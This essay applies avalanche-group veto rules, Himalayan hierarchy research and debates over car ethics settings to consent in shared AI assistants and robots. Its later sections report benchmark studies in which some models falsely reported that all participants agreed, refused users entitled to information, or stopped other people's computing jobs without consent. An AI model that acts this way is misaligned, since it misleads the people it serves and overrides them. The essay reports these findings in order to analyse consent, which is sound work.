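Friends who travel without a guide have no school to inform them of the risks, so they have to make promises to one another. The American Institute for Avalanche Research and Education (AIARE) teaches groups to agree to travel together, decide together, listen to everyone, challenge assumptions and respect any veto.

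### Turning back

Some decisions are best made before a ski group sets out. AIARE's *Plan where to go* has the group agree which terrain it will avoid that day, whatever it looks like on arrival. AIARE's *Plan summary and review* explains that people can justify a lot of bad decisions under pressure. A skier who has climbed for four hours wants the descent more than she did at breakfast, and she will find reasons to think it is safe.

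Groups also choose places where they will stop and decide whether to go on. A group might agree to stop at the foot of a steep bowl, and to turn back there if it is after one o'clock or if more than 30 cm of new snow has fallen. Everyone then knows what they are agreeing to, and nobody has to disappoint the others by being the one who asks to turn back.

Groups differ in who chooses the route. A guided party usually follows its guide, but many groups have nobody in charge. *Skiing in avalanche terrain with or without a leader*, by Guang, Ahonen and colleagues, cites an earlier field survey in which 96 of 221 backcountry skiers had no leader, even an informal one. The American Institute for Avalanche Research and Education (AIARE) recommends that groups decide by consensus. A leader can run the conversation, and another member can act as devil's advocate by arguing against the group's plan.

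AIARE teaches a *veto rule*, under which the group drops a plan if any member still objects, even on a gut feeling. The others are supposed to change the plan rather than persuade the person who objected. The rule protects inexperienced members, who might be right about the snow and still lose an argument with someone who has skied for 20 years. Because a veto leaves the group needing another plan, AIARE tells groups to prepare several routes that suit everyone's fitness and skill.

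Turning back can be dangerous too. In the late 1980s, an instructor and three students from the National Outdoor Leadership School were climbing Mount Warren in Wyoming when the weather worsened. The instructor gave up the summit and began lowering the students down steep rock, one at a time. The third student knocked loose a rock the size of a small watermelon. It bounced off the wall and killed the first student, who was standing well clear of the expected line of fall. Hunt reports that an investigation found the party had acted prudently. Retreat may still have been the best choice, since climbing on in bad weather could have been worse.

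### Four decision rules

A group can let its leader decide alone, let her decide after asking the others, take a majority vote, or give everyone a veto. *Safety in numbers* (Ebert and Morreau, 2022) compares such rules using Condorcet's jury theorem. Under this theorem, a majority is more likely to be right than any single member if all the members are equally good judges, each is right more than half the time, and they make their mistakes independently.

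Suppose three skiers each judge a slope correctly 70 percent of the time, whether it is safe or dangerous, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

With a veto, the group skis only if all three think the slope is safe. The chance that all three overlook a danger is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, so they refuse a dangerous slope 97.3 percent of the time. But the chance that all three recognize a safe slope is only 0.7³, or 34.3 percent, so they also refuse a safe one 65.7 percent of the time.

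A leader who asks the other two what they think, and changes her mind only when both disagree with her, always ends up with the majority. If she follows her original plan whatever they say, asking them has no effect on the decision.

| Rule | Dangerous slopes refused | Safe slopes skied |
|---|---|---|
| Leader decides alone | 70% | 70% |
| Leader asks, and gives way if both others disagree | 78.4% | 78.4% |
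| Majority vote | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Veto | 97.3% | 34.3% |

The value of a veto depends on what the group loses by refusing a slope. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 slopes are dangerous. A group that votes by majority will ski about 22 dangerous slopes and 706 safe ones, while a group with a veto will ski 3 dangerous slopes and 309 safe ones. The group with a veto gives up about 21 safe descents for each dangerous one it avoids. That is a good exchange if each refusal loses only an afternoon's fun, but a bad one if the group is carrying an injured man to hospital.

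A veto also rules out many more safe slopes as the group grows. Ten equally good judges would all recognize a safe slope less than 3 percent of the time, so if each had a veto, they would reject nearly all of them. Most experts prefer groups of three to five for other reasons, according to Avalanche Canada, and a veto is still workable at the lower end of that range.

A group with an expert leader can do better by letting her decide alone than by voting. If she is right 90 percent of the time and her two companions are each right 70 percent of the time, a majority vote is right 86.8 percent of the time. With companions like these, voting does better only if the leader is right less than about 84 percent of the time.

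However, Ebert and Morreau point out that the relevant figure is a person's chance of being right about this slope today, which can be much lower than her record suggests. A weak layer in the snow may be more easily disturbed than any of the group's tests indicated. If that leaves each of the three skiers with only a 30 percent chance of recognizing the danger, a majority will recognize it 21.6 percent of the time, but a veto would stop the group 65.7 percent of the time. This is a strong argument for a veto when people can't tell how good their evidence is.

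When a group votes on three or more slopes two at a time, majorities can judge A safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A, even though each member's own ranking is consistent. Ebert and Morreau propose that everyone score each slope's danger from 1 to 5 and that the group use the middle score. This always produces a consistent ranking, though slopes can tie. But if three members score a slope 2, 2 and 5, the middle score is 2, which hides that one of them thinks the slope is extremely dangerous. A group that uses scores should therefore keep the veto as well.

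All these percentages concern a question with a right answer, such as whether the slope will avalanche. Ebert and Morreau distinguish this from the question of whether the risk is worth taking. Two skiers might agree that the chance of an avalanche is 1 in 1,000, and one might still refuse because she has a baby at home. Her veto is a refusal to consent, not a mistake that the others can correct by outvoting her. Ebert and Morreau accept that it may be wrong to force someone into a high-stakes descent just because most of the group finds it safe enough.

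It seems best for the group to pool its judgements about the snow and then let any member refuse the danger that remains. Her refusal has to stop everyone only if the group can't safely split up. If she can wait in a hut with a friend, the others may go on.

### Following the leader

The results change if people don't judge for themselves. If two of the three skiers adopt the leader's opinion, all three always agree, and the group is right only 70 percent of the time under any of the rules. If only one skier does, a majority vote is still no better than the leader deciding alone, because the leader and the follower can always outvote the third skier. But if any member can veto, the group still refuses 91 percent of dangerous slopes.

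Avalanche instructors call excessive trust in an apparent expert the *expert halo*. The group may trust her because she is older or has been lucky so far. Ebert and Morreau note that even when she deserves their trust, the others may pay less attention to the snow, so she decides with less evidence than the group could have given her.

People can also have a veto and not use it. When a criminal jury must be unanimous, each juror can block a verdict. Ebert and Morreau cite a study of 3,500 jurors in which more than a third of the juries included someone who would privately have voted against the verdict. Climbers can be reluctant to object too. In 1996, several people died on Everest in two commercial expeditions, Mountain Madness and Adventure Consultants. The management scholar Roberto (2015) argues that members kept quiet about their concerns, partly because of the status hierarchy in the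 teams, and that their silence was one of the causes of the deaths.

Guang and colleagues surveyed 215 backcountry skiers about their latest group trip, and only ten said they had kept an opinion to themselves or simply followed the group. Skiers with a leader trusted their companions about as much as skiers without one, and were no more confident in the group's decisions. But the respondents were volunteers from a research panel and an avalanche course, and nearly all were men. They also rated their own trips from memory, so the survey doesn't show whether they decided well.

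Ebert and Morreau suggest a way to protect independent judgement. After the group has shared its evidence, but before anyone argues for an answer, each skier secretly hands one member a card, red for "not safe" or black for "safe". They then discuss the evidence and vote again in secret. If this is impractical on a windy ridge, they can all show thumbs up or down at the same moment. With the Swiss checklist *SOCIAL* (Zweifel 2016), each skier asks herself whether she would make the same decision if she were alone.

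Nobody knows how many deaths such methods prevent. Ebert and Morreau acknowledge that their advice has not been tested on avalanche groups. Of the 70 papers in the review by Hetland and colleagues, only three used random sampling, and about 50 relied on whoever was easy to recruit. *Keeping pace with human factors in avalanche decision-making* (Hetland, Myksvoll and colleagues, 2026) updates that review with 35 newer papers, of which only three were mainly about social factors and group decisions. It calls for studies of whole groups and for study designs that can identify causes.

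### Hierarchy in the Himalayas

There is much more data on Himalayan climbing. *Hierarchical cultural values predict success and fatality in high-stakes teams* (Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky, 2015) analyses records of 30,625 climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 expeditions between 1905 and 2012. Expeditions from more hierarchical countries tended to have more climbers reach the top and more climbers die.

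The researchers measured hierarchy by a country's *power distance*, or how far its people accept that power is unequally distributed. According to IBTimes UK, China, Malaysia and Romania scored high, while Austria, Denmark and New Zealand scored low. The researchers also surveyed expert climbers from 27 countries, who expected a hierarchical culture to improve a team's coordination but make its members less comfortable speaking up. That would explain both results, because a team that doesn't argue climbs efficiently, but its leader may never hear that someone has noticed a crack in the snow.

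The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for risk preferences, environmental conditions, and characteristics of the expedition and the country. That makes it less likely that the cause is people from hierarchical countries taking more risks or choosing harder mountains. INSEAD's *The power of hierarchy in high-pressure situations* adds that the pattern appeared only among groups, not solo climbers. If a national willingness to take risks were the whole explanation, solo climbers should have shown the pattern too. This is good evidence that something about groups matters, although solo expeditions are rarer, so a difference among them would be harder to detect.

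The study's main weakness is that it measured the culture of countries, not the behaviour of teams, so it doesn't show whether a particular Romanian leader asked everyone's opinion or a Danish one ignored it. More deaths could also result from persistence rather than silence, since climbers who press on to the summit spend longer in the most dangerous places. The researchers also lacked reliable data to separate commercial expeditions from others. *f (Expedition Leader) = Authority + Open Ear* reports that Anicich suspects hierarchy matters more on commercial trips, where clients often don't know each other and may defer too much to the leader. The study supports the worry about deference but doesn't show that a veto, or any other rule, would have saved lives.

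*National Diversity Under Pressure*, a study of 2,756 non-commercial Himalayan expeditions, found that nationally mixed teams were more likely to suffer an injury or death. The study attributes this to members competing with one another and taking more risks to reach the summit. But research on 8,184 expeditions, described by Stanford GSB (2019), suggests that a shared identity can also lead a team to ignore what only some of its members know.

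Galinsky advises keeping the leader but giving lower-ranking people authority over particular tasks. For example, surgical teams put a nurse in charge of the safety checklist. An expedition could let its most junior member announce the turn-back time, so that she doesn't have to find the courage to challenge the leader.

### People who never joined the decision

Even when all the members of a Himalayan expedition agree to take a risk, they decide only for themselves, not for the people hired to carry loads and prepare the route. *The Price of the Peak*, a student project using Himalayan expedition records, counts 318 deaths among 15,731 hired workers, or about 2 percent.

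*The Price of the Peak* also compares where people died on Everest. Half of the hired workers who died were below about 5,800 metres, near the icefall and the lower camps, while the median altitude of client deaths was 8,200 metres. A careful vote among the clients on whether to try for the summit would do little to protect a worker who has to cross the icefall again with the clients' tents.

These workers took the job and often know the mountain better than the clients do, so they are not bystanders. But a man whose family depends on one season's wages may be unable to refuse a particular load. He needs a way to turn back without losing his pay, as does a safety driver in a test car. He should also have a say in how often the expedition sends people through the icefall.

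Rescuers have agreed to a dangerous job in general, and they can decide whether a particular rescue is too dangerous. But the group that needs them creates the danger, and rescuers will find it hard to refuse when someone is dying. A group deciding whether to ski should therefore count the risk to rescuers, even if its own members are all willing to take the chance.

Parties further down the mountain have the strongest complaint. Suppose three skiers want to descend a slope above a group that is eating lunch and doesn't know they are there. Even a unanimous vote among the skiers doesn't give them permission to send an avalanche onto the people below. The skiers should wait, warn the group or choose another slope. Research on avalanche decisions offers little help here. Hetland and colleagues left out road users and residents in avalanche areas, on the grounds that the authorities make the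 decisions about their safety.

### What carries over to machines

A veto needs a safe fallback. If the son shouts "stop" while the home robot is carrying hot tea, freezing in the hall with the cup within the toddler's reach may be the worst thing the robot can do. It should first put the cup somewhere high. Sometimes no option is neutral. If one co-user objects to leaving the back door unlocked and another objects to locking it, the door must still be one or the other, so the household needs to agree on a default beforehand, such as locking the door and leaving a key with a neighbour.

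The alternative to going on can also get worse during a journey, which is why skiers decide at the foot of the bowl, before they start climbing. Similarly, if heavy rain has made a driverless taxi's trip more dangerous, the taxi should tell its passenger at the last good stopping point before the motorway, while she can still get out.

Consent given early no longer holds when the conditions behind it change. A skier who agreed to a route in clear weather has not agreed to it in a storm, and the same is true of a driver whose car's speed profile changes with a software update. The system should ask again after a significant change, ideally while a refusal can still affect the outcome. If it asks too often, people will press "yes" without reading.

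A climber at 8,000 metres who can't get down alone will follow the leader wherever he goes, so her following him is very weak evidence that she agrees. The same is true of a passenger in a moving car, or of a grandmother who has nowhere else to live. Because they aren't free to leave, the operator shouldn't record their silence as consent.

People can also defer to an AI system as expedition members defer to an expert leader. If a car's display says a route is safe and all three passengers tap "agree", their approval may add no more information than two silent followers add to a leader's opinion. Software that settles disagreements between users could at least collect their answers before showing its own. Comparing the assessments of three cars would not help much if they all ran the same software, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

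The comparison with expeditions doesn't hold when a machine acts among strangers. Expedition members chose the danger and hope to gain from it. They can meet the night before, and friends may know who says "I'm fine" when she isn't. Even on mountains, such care seems to depend on the setting. Savage and Torgler find that climbers became less willing to help others as Himalayan expeditions became commercial, though other causes could explain the correlation.

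A guide who chooses a dangerous slope usually has to ski it herself, which gives her a reason to be careful. When a taxi passes too close to a cyclist, the passengers get home sooner, but the cyclist bears most of the danger. She has never met them and has no way to refuse the risk.

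## What users may choose for one another and for outsiders

When the woman driving to the station picks the "Mad Max" speed profile, she chooses for her passengers and the cyclists as well as for herself. An *ethics setting* is a control or fixed rule that sets how much weight a vehicle gives its occupants relative to everyone else. A speed profile is partly an ethics setting, because it trades the cyclists' safety for the occupants' time. Some writers would let the passenger choose the ethics setting, others would fix it by law, and at least one would abolish it.

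### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a driverless car with a dial that sets how it acts in an unavoidable crash. On the altruistic setting, the car sacrifices its passengers to save people outside. The egoistic setting does the reverse, and the impartial setting saves as many people as possible.

Real crashes are uncertain, so they also describe a continuous dial. A setting of x gives the passenger's life a weight of x and an outsider's life a weight of 1 − x. Suppose swerving endangers only the passenger and going straight endangers only the outsider. The car compares

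x × chance that the passenger dies if it swerves

with

(1 − x) × chance that the outsider dies if it goes straight

and takes the course with the lower result. In their example x is 0.6, so the passenger's life counts one and a half times as much as the outsider's. Swerving has a 50 percent chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90 percent chance of killing the outsider. The results are 0.30 and 0.36, so the car swerves. If going straight had only a 70 percent chance of killing the outsider, the second result would be 0.28 and the car would go straight. An impartial car, with x at 0.5, would swerve in both cases. In the second case, then, the passenger's setting raises the chance that somebody dies from 50 to 70 percent.

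The far end of the dial, where x is 1, is much worse. The outsider's life has no weight there, so the car would drive into someone to spare its passenger a one-in-a-million chance of death.

The argument for the dial is mainly legal. A driver who kills a pedestrian to save her own life may escape punishment through the defence of necessity, which covers some harm that people do to escape a serious and present danger. A programmer who makes the same choice in an office is not in danger, so it is controversial whether the defence covers him. Contissa and colleagues think no legal system would let him program a car to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger. If the passenger sets the dial, she is choosing to save her own life, and the defence may apply. She could still have to pay compensation, and Contissa and colleagues expect the egoistic setting to cost more to insure.

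A terrified driver with half a second to react is easy to excuse. Applying the same defence to a passenger who turns a dial in her driveway stretches it a long way, because she has plenty of time to think and nothing is threatening her yet. Her insurance would help the victim's family, but compensating them afterwards doesn't give her permission to cause the death.

The dial is easier to defend in the altruistic direction. A passenger travelling alone who chooses the altruistic setting consents to more danger to herself. If three friends are in the car, she also accepts that danger for them, whether or not they agree. Contissa and colleagues mention that a driver might change the setting when she has a child on board. The child's presence is a good reason not to choose the altruistic setting, but it doesn't make a child on the pavement matter less.

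### One setting for everybody

Gogoll and Müller want the government to impose a single ethics setting for autonomous vehicles. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović describes their argument that personal settings would create a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does better by choosing selfishly, whatever the others do, yet everyone would be better off if nobody did. The table gives invented figures for one person's yearly risk of dying in traffic, per million.

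| | Everyone else is impartial | Everyone else protects themselves |
|---|---|---|
| She is impartial | 8 | 11 |
| She protects herself | 7 | 10 |

A user who protects herself lowers her own risk by 1, whatever others choose. But if everyone does this, everyone's risk is 10 instead of 8, which in a country of 50 million people means 500 deaths a year rather than 400. Each person who switches adds a total of 3 to the risk of others, which nobody notices because it is spread over millions of people. Gogoll and Müller conclude that only state regulation can get everyone to 8, by requiring every car to minimize harm to all the people affected.

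People seem tempted to be selfish. Bracanović cites a poll in which 64 percent of participants said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves. But the temptation may be weaker for the small risks of everyday driving. When Krügel and Uhl asked people to position a car in ordinary traffic, imagining themselves inside it made little difference to their choices.

The larger weakness is the assumption that people are inside and outside cars about equally often. Suppose this is true on average, that 4 of the 8 in the table comes from time in cars and 4 from time on foot, and that cars which protect their occupants endanger only people on foot. When everyone protects themselves, the risk in cars falls to 3 and the risk on foot rises to 7, which gives the same 10 as before. The other two figures also still hold, since 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 7 = 11. But someone who is always in a car or always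 on foot has double the risk for that way of travelling.

| | All cars impartial | All cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Half in cars, half on foot | 8 | 10 |
| Always in a car | 8 | 6 |
| Always on foot | 8 | 14 |

A man who always drives is safer if every car is on a selfish setting, and so is anyone who spends more than three quarters of their travelling time in a car. These people gain from the danger to a woman who always walks, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma with her, and appealing to their interests won't persuade them to accept the mandatory setting. She has no setting of her own to change in response.

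So Gogoll and Müller can't claim that a mandatory setting is in everyone's interest. But the case for one is stronger than before, because it would protect pedestrians from a risk they did not choose and do not benefit from.

Requiring driverless cars to be impartial could backfire if it put people off using them, and Contissa and colleagues warn that many people might refuse. Suppose people who keep driving themselves face a risk of 20, leaving aside any extra danger they cause to others. If a share p of the population refuses, the average risk is 8 + 12p, which exceeds the 10 for all-selfish cars once more than a sixth refuse. Beyond that point, letting every car be selfish would save lives overall, but pedestrians would face more risk because drivers were unwilling to use impartial cars.

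The law could require every car to give the safety of people outside it at least an agreed weight, instead of fixing the exact weight. Passengers could choose to give more, but nobody could gain an advantage by giving less than the minimum.

### Cars with no ethics setting

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He wants cars to have no programmed rule for choosing one human life over another. He argues that selfish settings use other people merely as means, which Kant forbade. A customer may presume that a delivery driver consents to bring a pizza, but not that he consents to the customer's car running him over to avoid hitting a truck. In his view, a state that mandates a setting commits the same wrong, and a majority vote can't justify it.

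He thinks utilitarians should object too. Most of them reject killing one healthy patient to save five others with his organs, partly because people who heard of it would fear hospitals. Cars that sacrificed some people for others might cause similar fear.

Bracanović is right about presumed consent, but it is less clear that the car uses anyone. The surgeon needs the healthy patient's organs, whereas swerving onto the pavement would work just as well if the pavement were empty. The pedestrian's death is a side effect, as with the bystanders in Walen's account of medical research, so it is a different wrong from the surgeon's, though not necessarily a small one.

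A car can also do without a setting only for crashes. Engineers could program it to brake in a straight line, whoever is in front of it. But on the street with the bicycle lane, the car must take some position in its lane, and each position divides the risk differently. If the menu doesn't let users choose, the company chooses for them. For example, the US company Waymo's driverless taxis have only one driving style. Zipper reports in *How Tesla's 'Mad Max mode' raises concerns for self-driving car safety* that Waymo has adjusted it to be "confidently assertive".

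### What happened with Mad Max

Tesla offered its Mad Max driving mode briefly in 2018 and brought it back on 16 October 2025, according to EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla's 'Mad Max' FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025). Shepardson of Reuters reported that Tesla reposted a message recommending the mode to people running late. One driver published a video of his car passing a 65 mph sign at 82 mph.

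Drivers could always speed by pressing the accelerator. With Mad Max, a driver can choose faster driving once and get it on every later trip, without deciding each time whether the street is suitable for it.

The US regulator, NHTSA, announced its questions eight days after the release, holding the driver responsible. It was already investigating whether Tesla's software broke traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) dates that investigation to 7 October. The investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. These figures, which news stories about Mad Max often quote, aren't evidence against the mode, because NHTSA had the reports before Tesla brought it back.

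The questions about Mad Max have had few public results so far, and Tesla's manual still lists the profile. In December 2025 the regulator declined to give Zipper an update. In July 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) listed the October investigation but mentioned no result. By then the regulator had moved an older investigation, about crashes in fog and other poor visibility, to a stage that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars.

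Drivers have lost such a choice before. In 2022 Tesla recalled more than 50,000 vehicles to remove a "rolling stop" feature, according to Insurance Business' *Tesla's 'Mad Max' mode draws scrutiny as US regulators probe aggressive driving*.

It is reasonable to hold the driver responsible, since she picks the profile and can override it. But Tesla decided how the Mad Max profile drives. Koopman, the safety researcher, complained to Zipper that a company can decide to break the law while the driver suffers the consequences. In August 2025, however, a Florida jury refused to put all the blame on the driver for a death involving Autopilot, Tesla's less advanced system, and awarded the victim's family $243 million. Tesla appealed.

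Removing a profile would not stop drivers from hurting people. In June 2026 a Tesla in Katy, Texas, left a residential street at over 70 mph, hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman in her front room. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but federal investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, Condon reports. He should answer for that choice, but his case does not justify a company offering dangerous speeds as an option.

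The regulator's answer also depends on there being a driver. In September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no conventional steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A month later the regulator began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The evidence so far is thin, as NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) mentions three video links and no crashes, but if the allegation is true, there is no human driver to blame.

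The investor Reilly Brennan told Zipper that in a few years robotaxi riders may be able to choose from three or four levels of assertiveness. A rider without a driving licence could then put cyclists in more danger.

### What say the passengers had

The driver's sister, riding as a passenger, has very little say in which profile the car uses. She can ask for a gentler one, but the driver can refuse. Because the car saves the driver's profile, passengers may also be subject to a choice the driver made days earlier.

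A car could instead ask before it sets off. Each adult would name the fastest profile she accepts, a parent would answer for a child, and the car would use the slowest answer. This veto works well here because driving more gently is usually a safe fallback. It needs a lower limit, or one nervous passenger could make everyone travel in the slow "Sloth" profile. The natural limit is an ordinary, law-abiding profile.

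The car should not reveal who gave the slowest answer, since someone who depends on the driver for lifts may otherwise say what the driver wants to hear. (With only two adults in the car this won't help, because the driver knows her own answer.)

Even a unanimous vote for Mad Max would not count as permission from the people outside, just as the skiers could not consent for the group eating lunch below them.

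### One assistant with several users

People who share an assistant have a problem because developers mostly train language models to serve one person at a time. Chat systems have a single role for the user, so when a family shares one, the software puts everyone's requests into that role with names attached.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested how well 26 models cope. They describe the assistant's task as choosing the action that maximizes

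Σ w(i) × U(i)

where U(i) is how well the action serves user *i* and w(i) is that user's priority. The assistant must also obey rules about whose instructions take precedence and who may see what. The priorities come from outside. The researchers set them in advance, and the assistant's job is to follow them.

The first test gives the model conflicting instructions from people of different rank. For example, a chief executive might tell it to halt a project while an engineer asks it to continue. The model must choose which requests to accept and then carry them out. The score for choosing penalizes both accepting requests it should refuse and refusing requests it should accept. A model that should accept four requests, but accepts those four plus a fifth, scores 2 × 4 ÷ (5 + 4), or 89 percent.

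In the second test, the model guards confidential information, such as a salary database. It must help people entitled to see it and turn away the others, some of whom lie about their authority. In the third, it has to find a meeting time for people who don't reveal all their constraints at once. The table shows the results for five of the models, in percent.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Helping authorized users | Arranging meetings |
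|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

The good models usually obey the right person, but they do worse when people disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94.2 percent of instructions correctly when users' requests were compatible and 86.8 percent when they conflicted. It almost never revealed a secret, but this was partly because it refused people who were entitled to an answer.

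Secrets also leaked more often as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score for keeping them fell from 99.7 percent in the first round to 91.1 percent by the tenth. A household assistant will be in use for years, so a short test before launch is weak evidence of whether it will keep the grandmother's medical news from her son.

Even the best model failed in one of every five attempts to arrange a meeting. Llama 3 70B sometimes reported that everyone had agreed when one participant had explicitly said the time was impossible. This mistake would be more serious in an assistant that controls a home's locks, which could falsely report that the whole household had agreed to leave the back door open.

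The people and workplaces in these tests were synthetic, and another language model played the users in the second and third tests. The tests also measure obedience to a ranking, not whether the ranking is fair. Unlike a company with a chief executive, a family has no agreed order of rank, and Yang, Zhu and colleagues do not recommend using seniority alone. They want authority to come from explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent, and users to be able to contest a decision.

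At home, that means authority should depend on the decision being made. The grandmother decides whether the robot may help her out of a chair, even if her son bought it. The son decides for the toddler. Neither decides for the neighbour downstairs. The formula adds up only benefits to users, so her interests don't count unless someone writes a rule to protect her ceiling.

Economists call a person who delegates a task the *principal*. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) suggests that an AI system's principals can include the people it affects as well as its users and developers. On this view, a system can work exactly as its users intend and still be misaligned, because it serves one group at the expense of another. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, where the communities most affected have the least power to correct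 the software.

That seems right about interests, but it goes too far if it suggests that everyone affected may give orders. The neighbour shouldn't be able to tell the robot to stop making tea. A developer's rules for an assistant should separate whose instructions it follows from whose safety it protects. A person who isn't a user may lack authority over the assistant and still have a claim to protection that no user may waive.

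### Weighing co-users' reasons

A robot could also ask people why they disagree. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that tests frail older people's balance and walking. When a test goes wrong, a caregiver may want to repeat it and the patient may not. The robot treats their reasons and its own observations as arguments for or against each option.

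Every argument and option starts with a score of 0.5. To update an option, the robot adds the scores of the arguments for it and subtracts the scores of those against it. Call the result E. The option's new score is

0.5 + 0.5 × E² ÷ (1 + E²) if E is positive

0.5 − 0.5 × E² ÷ (1 + E²) if E is negative

In their example, the caregiver argues for repeating the test because the robot sometimes measures badly and people deserve a second chance. The patient objects that she is short of time.

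E for repeating the test is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the score for repeating rises to 0.6. The score for not repeating falls to 0.4, so the robot decides to repeat the test.

Then the patient loses her balance. The robot adds the argument that she might fall, which her loss of balance strengthens to 0.6. E for repeating is now 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.6, or −0.1. The score for repeating drops to 0.495, below the 0.505 for not repeating, so the robot switches to not repeating.

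The method has an advantage over asking a language model to decide, because anyone can see which reason changed the result. But the arithmetic favours whoever gives more reasons. The patient could argue that she doesn't feel safe doing the physical tests, but by the same calculation, that argument alone would lose to the caregiver's two, 0.4 to 0.6, unless the robot itself detected a danger.

Civit and colleagues also calculated the result for all 262,144 combinations of arguments that could arise when the caregiver wants to repeat a test and the patient doesn't. The robot chose to repeat it in 13.4 percent of them. Without the arguments about falling, the figure was 39.2 percent. Because these are shares of possible combinations, they show that a real robot could overrule a patient but don't predict how often it would.

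A competent patient's refusal of a physical test should be final, however many reasons the caregiver has. Giving extra weight to the caregiver's expertise would make that refusal even easier to override, and Civit and colleagues acknowledge that it could put the caregiver's preferences ahead of the patient's autonomy. The method is better suited to disagreements in which nobody is refusing a risk to their own body, such as a disagreement about when the robot should vacuum the hall.

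### A separate assistant for each person

Co-users could each have their own assistant. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) distinguishes a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one person, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who moves between several people. One might expect people to do better with their own representatives than with a shared go-between.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared separate assistants with one shared assistant in 77 simulated scenarios, using up to five models. The separate assistants mostly did worse. In one setting, groups of 4 to 16 people placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and one person made a specific request. Some requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of medication. The shared assistant honoured the request about twice as often as separate assistants that could message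 one another.

In at least 94 percent of the completed orders and bookings, somebody had sent the request to the assistant that finalized the order, but that assistant had read the request before finalizing only 47 to 67 percent of the time. In about two thirds to three quarters of runs, assistants also edited the order against the request, for instance by removing an item the person had asked for.

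The researchers reran failed cases with a rule that no assistant could finalize the order while it had unread messages. Claude Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 percent of these reruns, compared with 46 percent when they reran the cases unchanged. Putting one assistant in charge of the checkout made almost no difference.

In another setting, researchers' AI assistants shared a computing budget that was too small for everyone's jobs. Assistants running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and its judgements were not checked against human ones. Runs with such interference usually produced more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it, so an operator who looked only at the total value of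 the work would reward assistants for overriding people.

A shared assistant isn't always better than separate ones. In a simulated clinic, assistants had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients by moving routine ones. Separate assistants running on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 70.5 percent of the time, against 84.3 percent for a shared one. With clearer instructions, including not to offer urgent patients an alternative instead, the separate assistants reached 95.3 percent. A shared assistant also has access to everyone's private information, which tests by Yang, Zhu and colleagues suggest it may reveal.

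A household could reasonably let people have their own assistants for private matters but have one system control the locks and the robot. That system should have to read any message from the mother before it leaves the back door unlocked for her son.

### Who may choose what

A user's choices can be sorted by who bears the risk. In the table, "occupants" means the people in the car or household whom the choice affects. A parent decides for a child. If the occupants can't agree, the more careful option applies.

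| Choice | Who may make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A gentler driving profile than the ordinary one, when alone | The user | It costs her only time |
| More protection for people outside, when alone | The user | She accepts the extra danger herself |
| Whether the robot helps her out of a chair | The user | It is her body, and nobody else may overrule her refusal |
| More protection for people outside, with passengers | All occupants | The passengers share the extra danger |
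| A brisker profile that stays within the law and adds no risk outside | All occupants | They share the danger and the time saved |
| Experimental software that is no riskier for people outside | All occupants | Booking an ordinary ride doesn't cover it |
| Leaving the back door unlocked until midnight | All occupants | Everyone asleep in the house runs the risk |
| Speeding or rolling through stop signs | Closed to users | People outside bear much of the danger |
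| Less weight for people outside than the legal minimum | Closed to users | No occupant can consent for them |
| Passing a cyclist more closely to save time | Closed to users | She bears most of the danger and gains nothing |
| Repeating a physical test that a competent patient has refused | Closed to other users | Their reasons don't replace her consent |

A choice can move from one category to another during a journey. If a woman gives people outside extra protection on her way to work and then stops to pick up a friend, she has to get the friend's consent or return to the ordinary setting.

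## Acting when there is no time to ask

Deciding who may choose what only helps when those people can answer. If the grandmother collapses while her son is at work, the robot can't ask her, and waiting may kill her. Hospitals face this problem every day, and they have one set of rules for treating patients who can't consent and a much stricter set for doing research on them.

### Treatment and research

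When an unconscious man arrives at a hospital bleeding to death, the surgeon can rely on presumed consent. The American Hospital Association's Patient's Bill of Rights allows this exception to informed consent when the need is urgent and the patient can't decide.

A researcher can't rely so heavily on what the man would probably say. In a randomized trial, chance decides which treatment he gets, and part of the purpose is to learn something that will help other people. He might want the surgeon to save him and still object to being enrolled in the trial.

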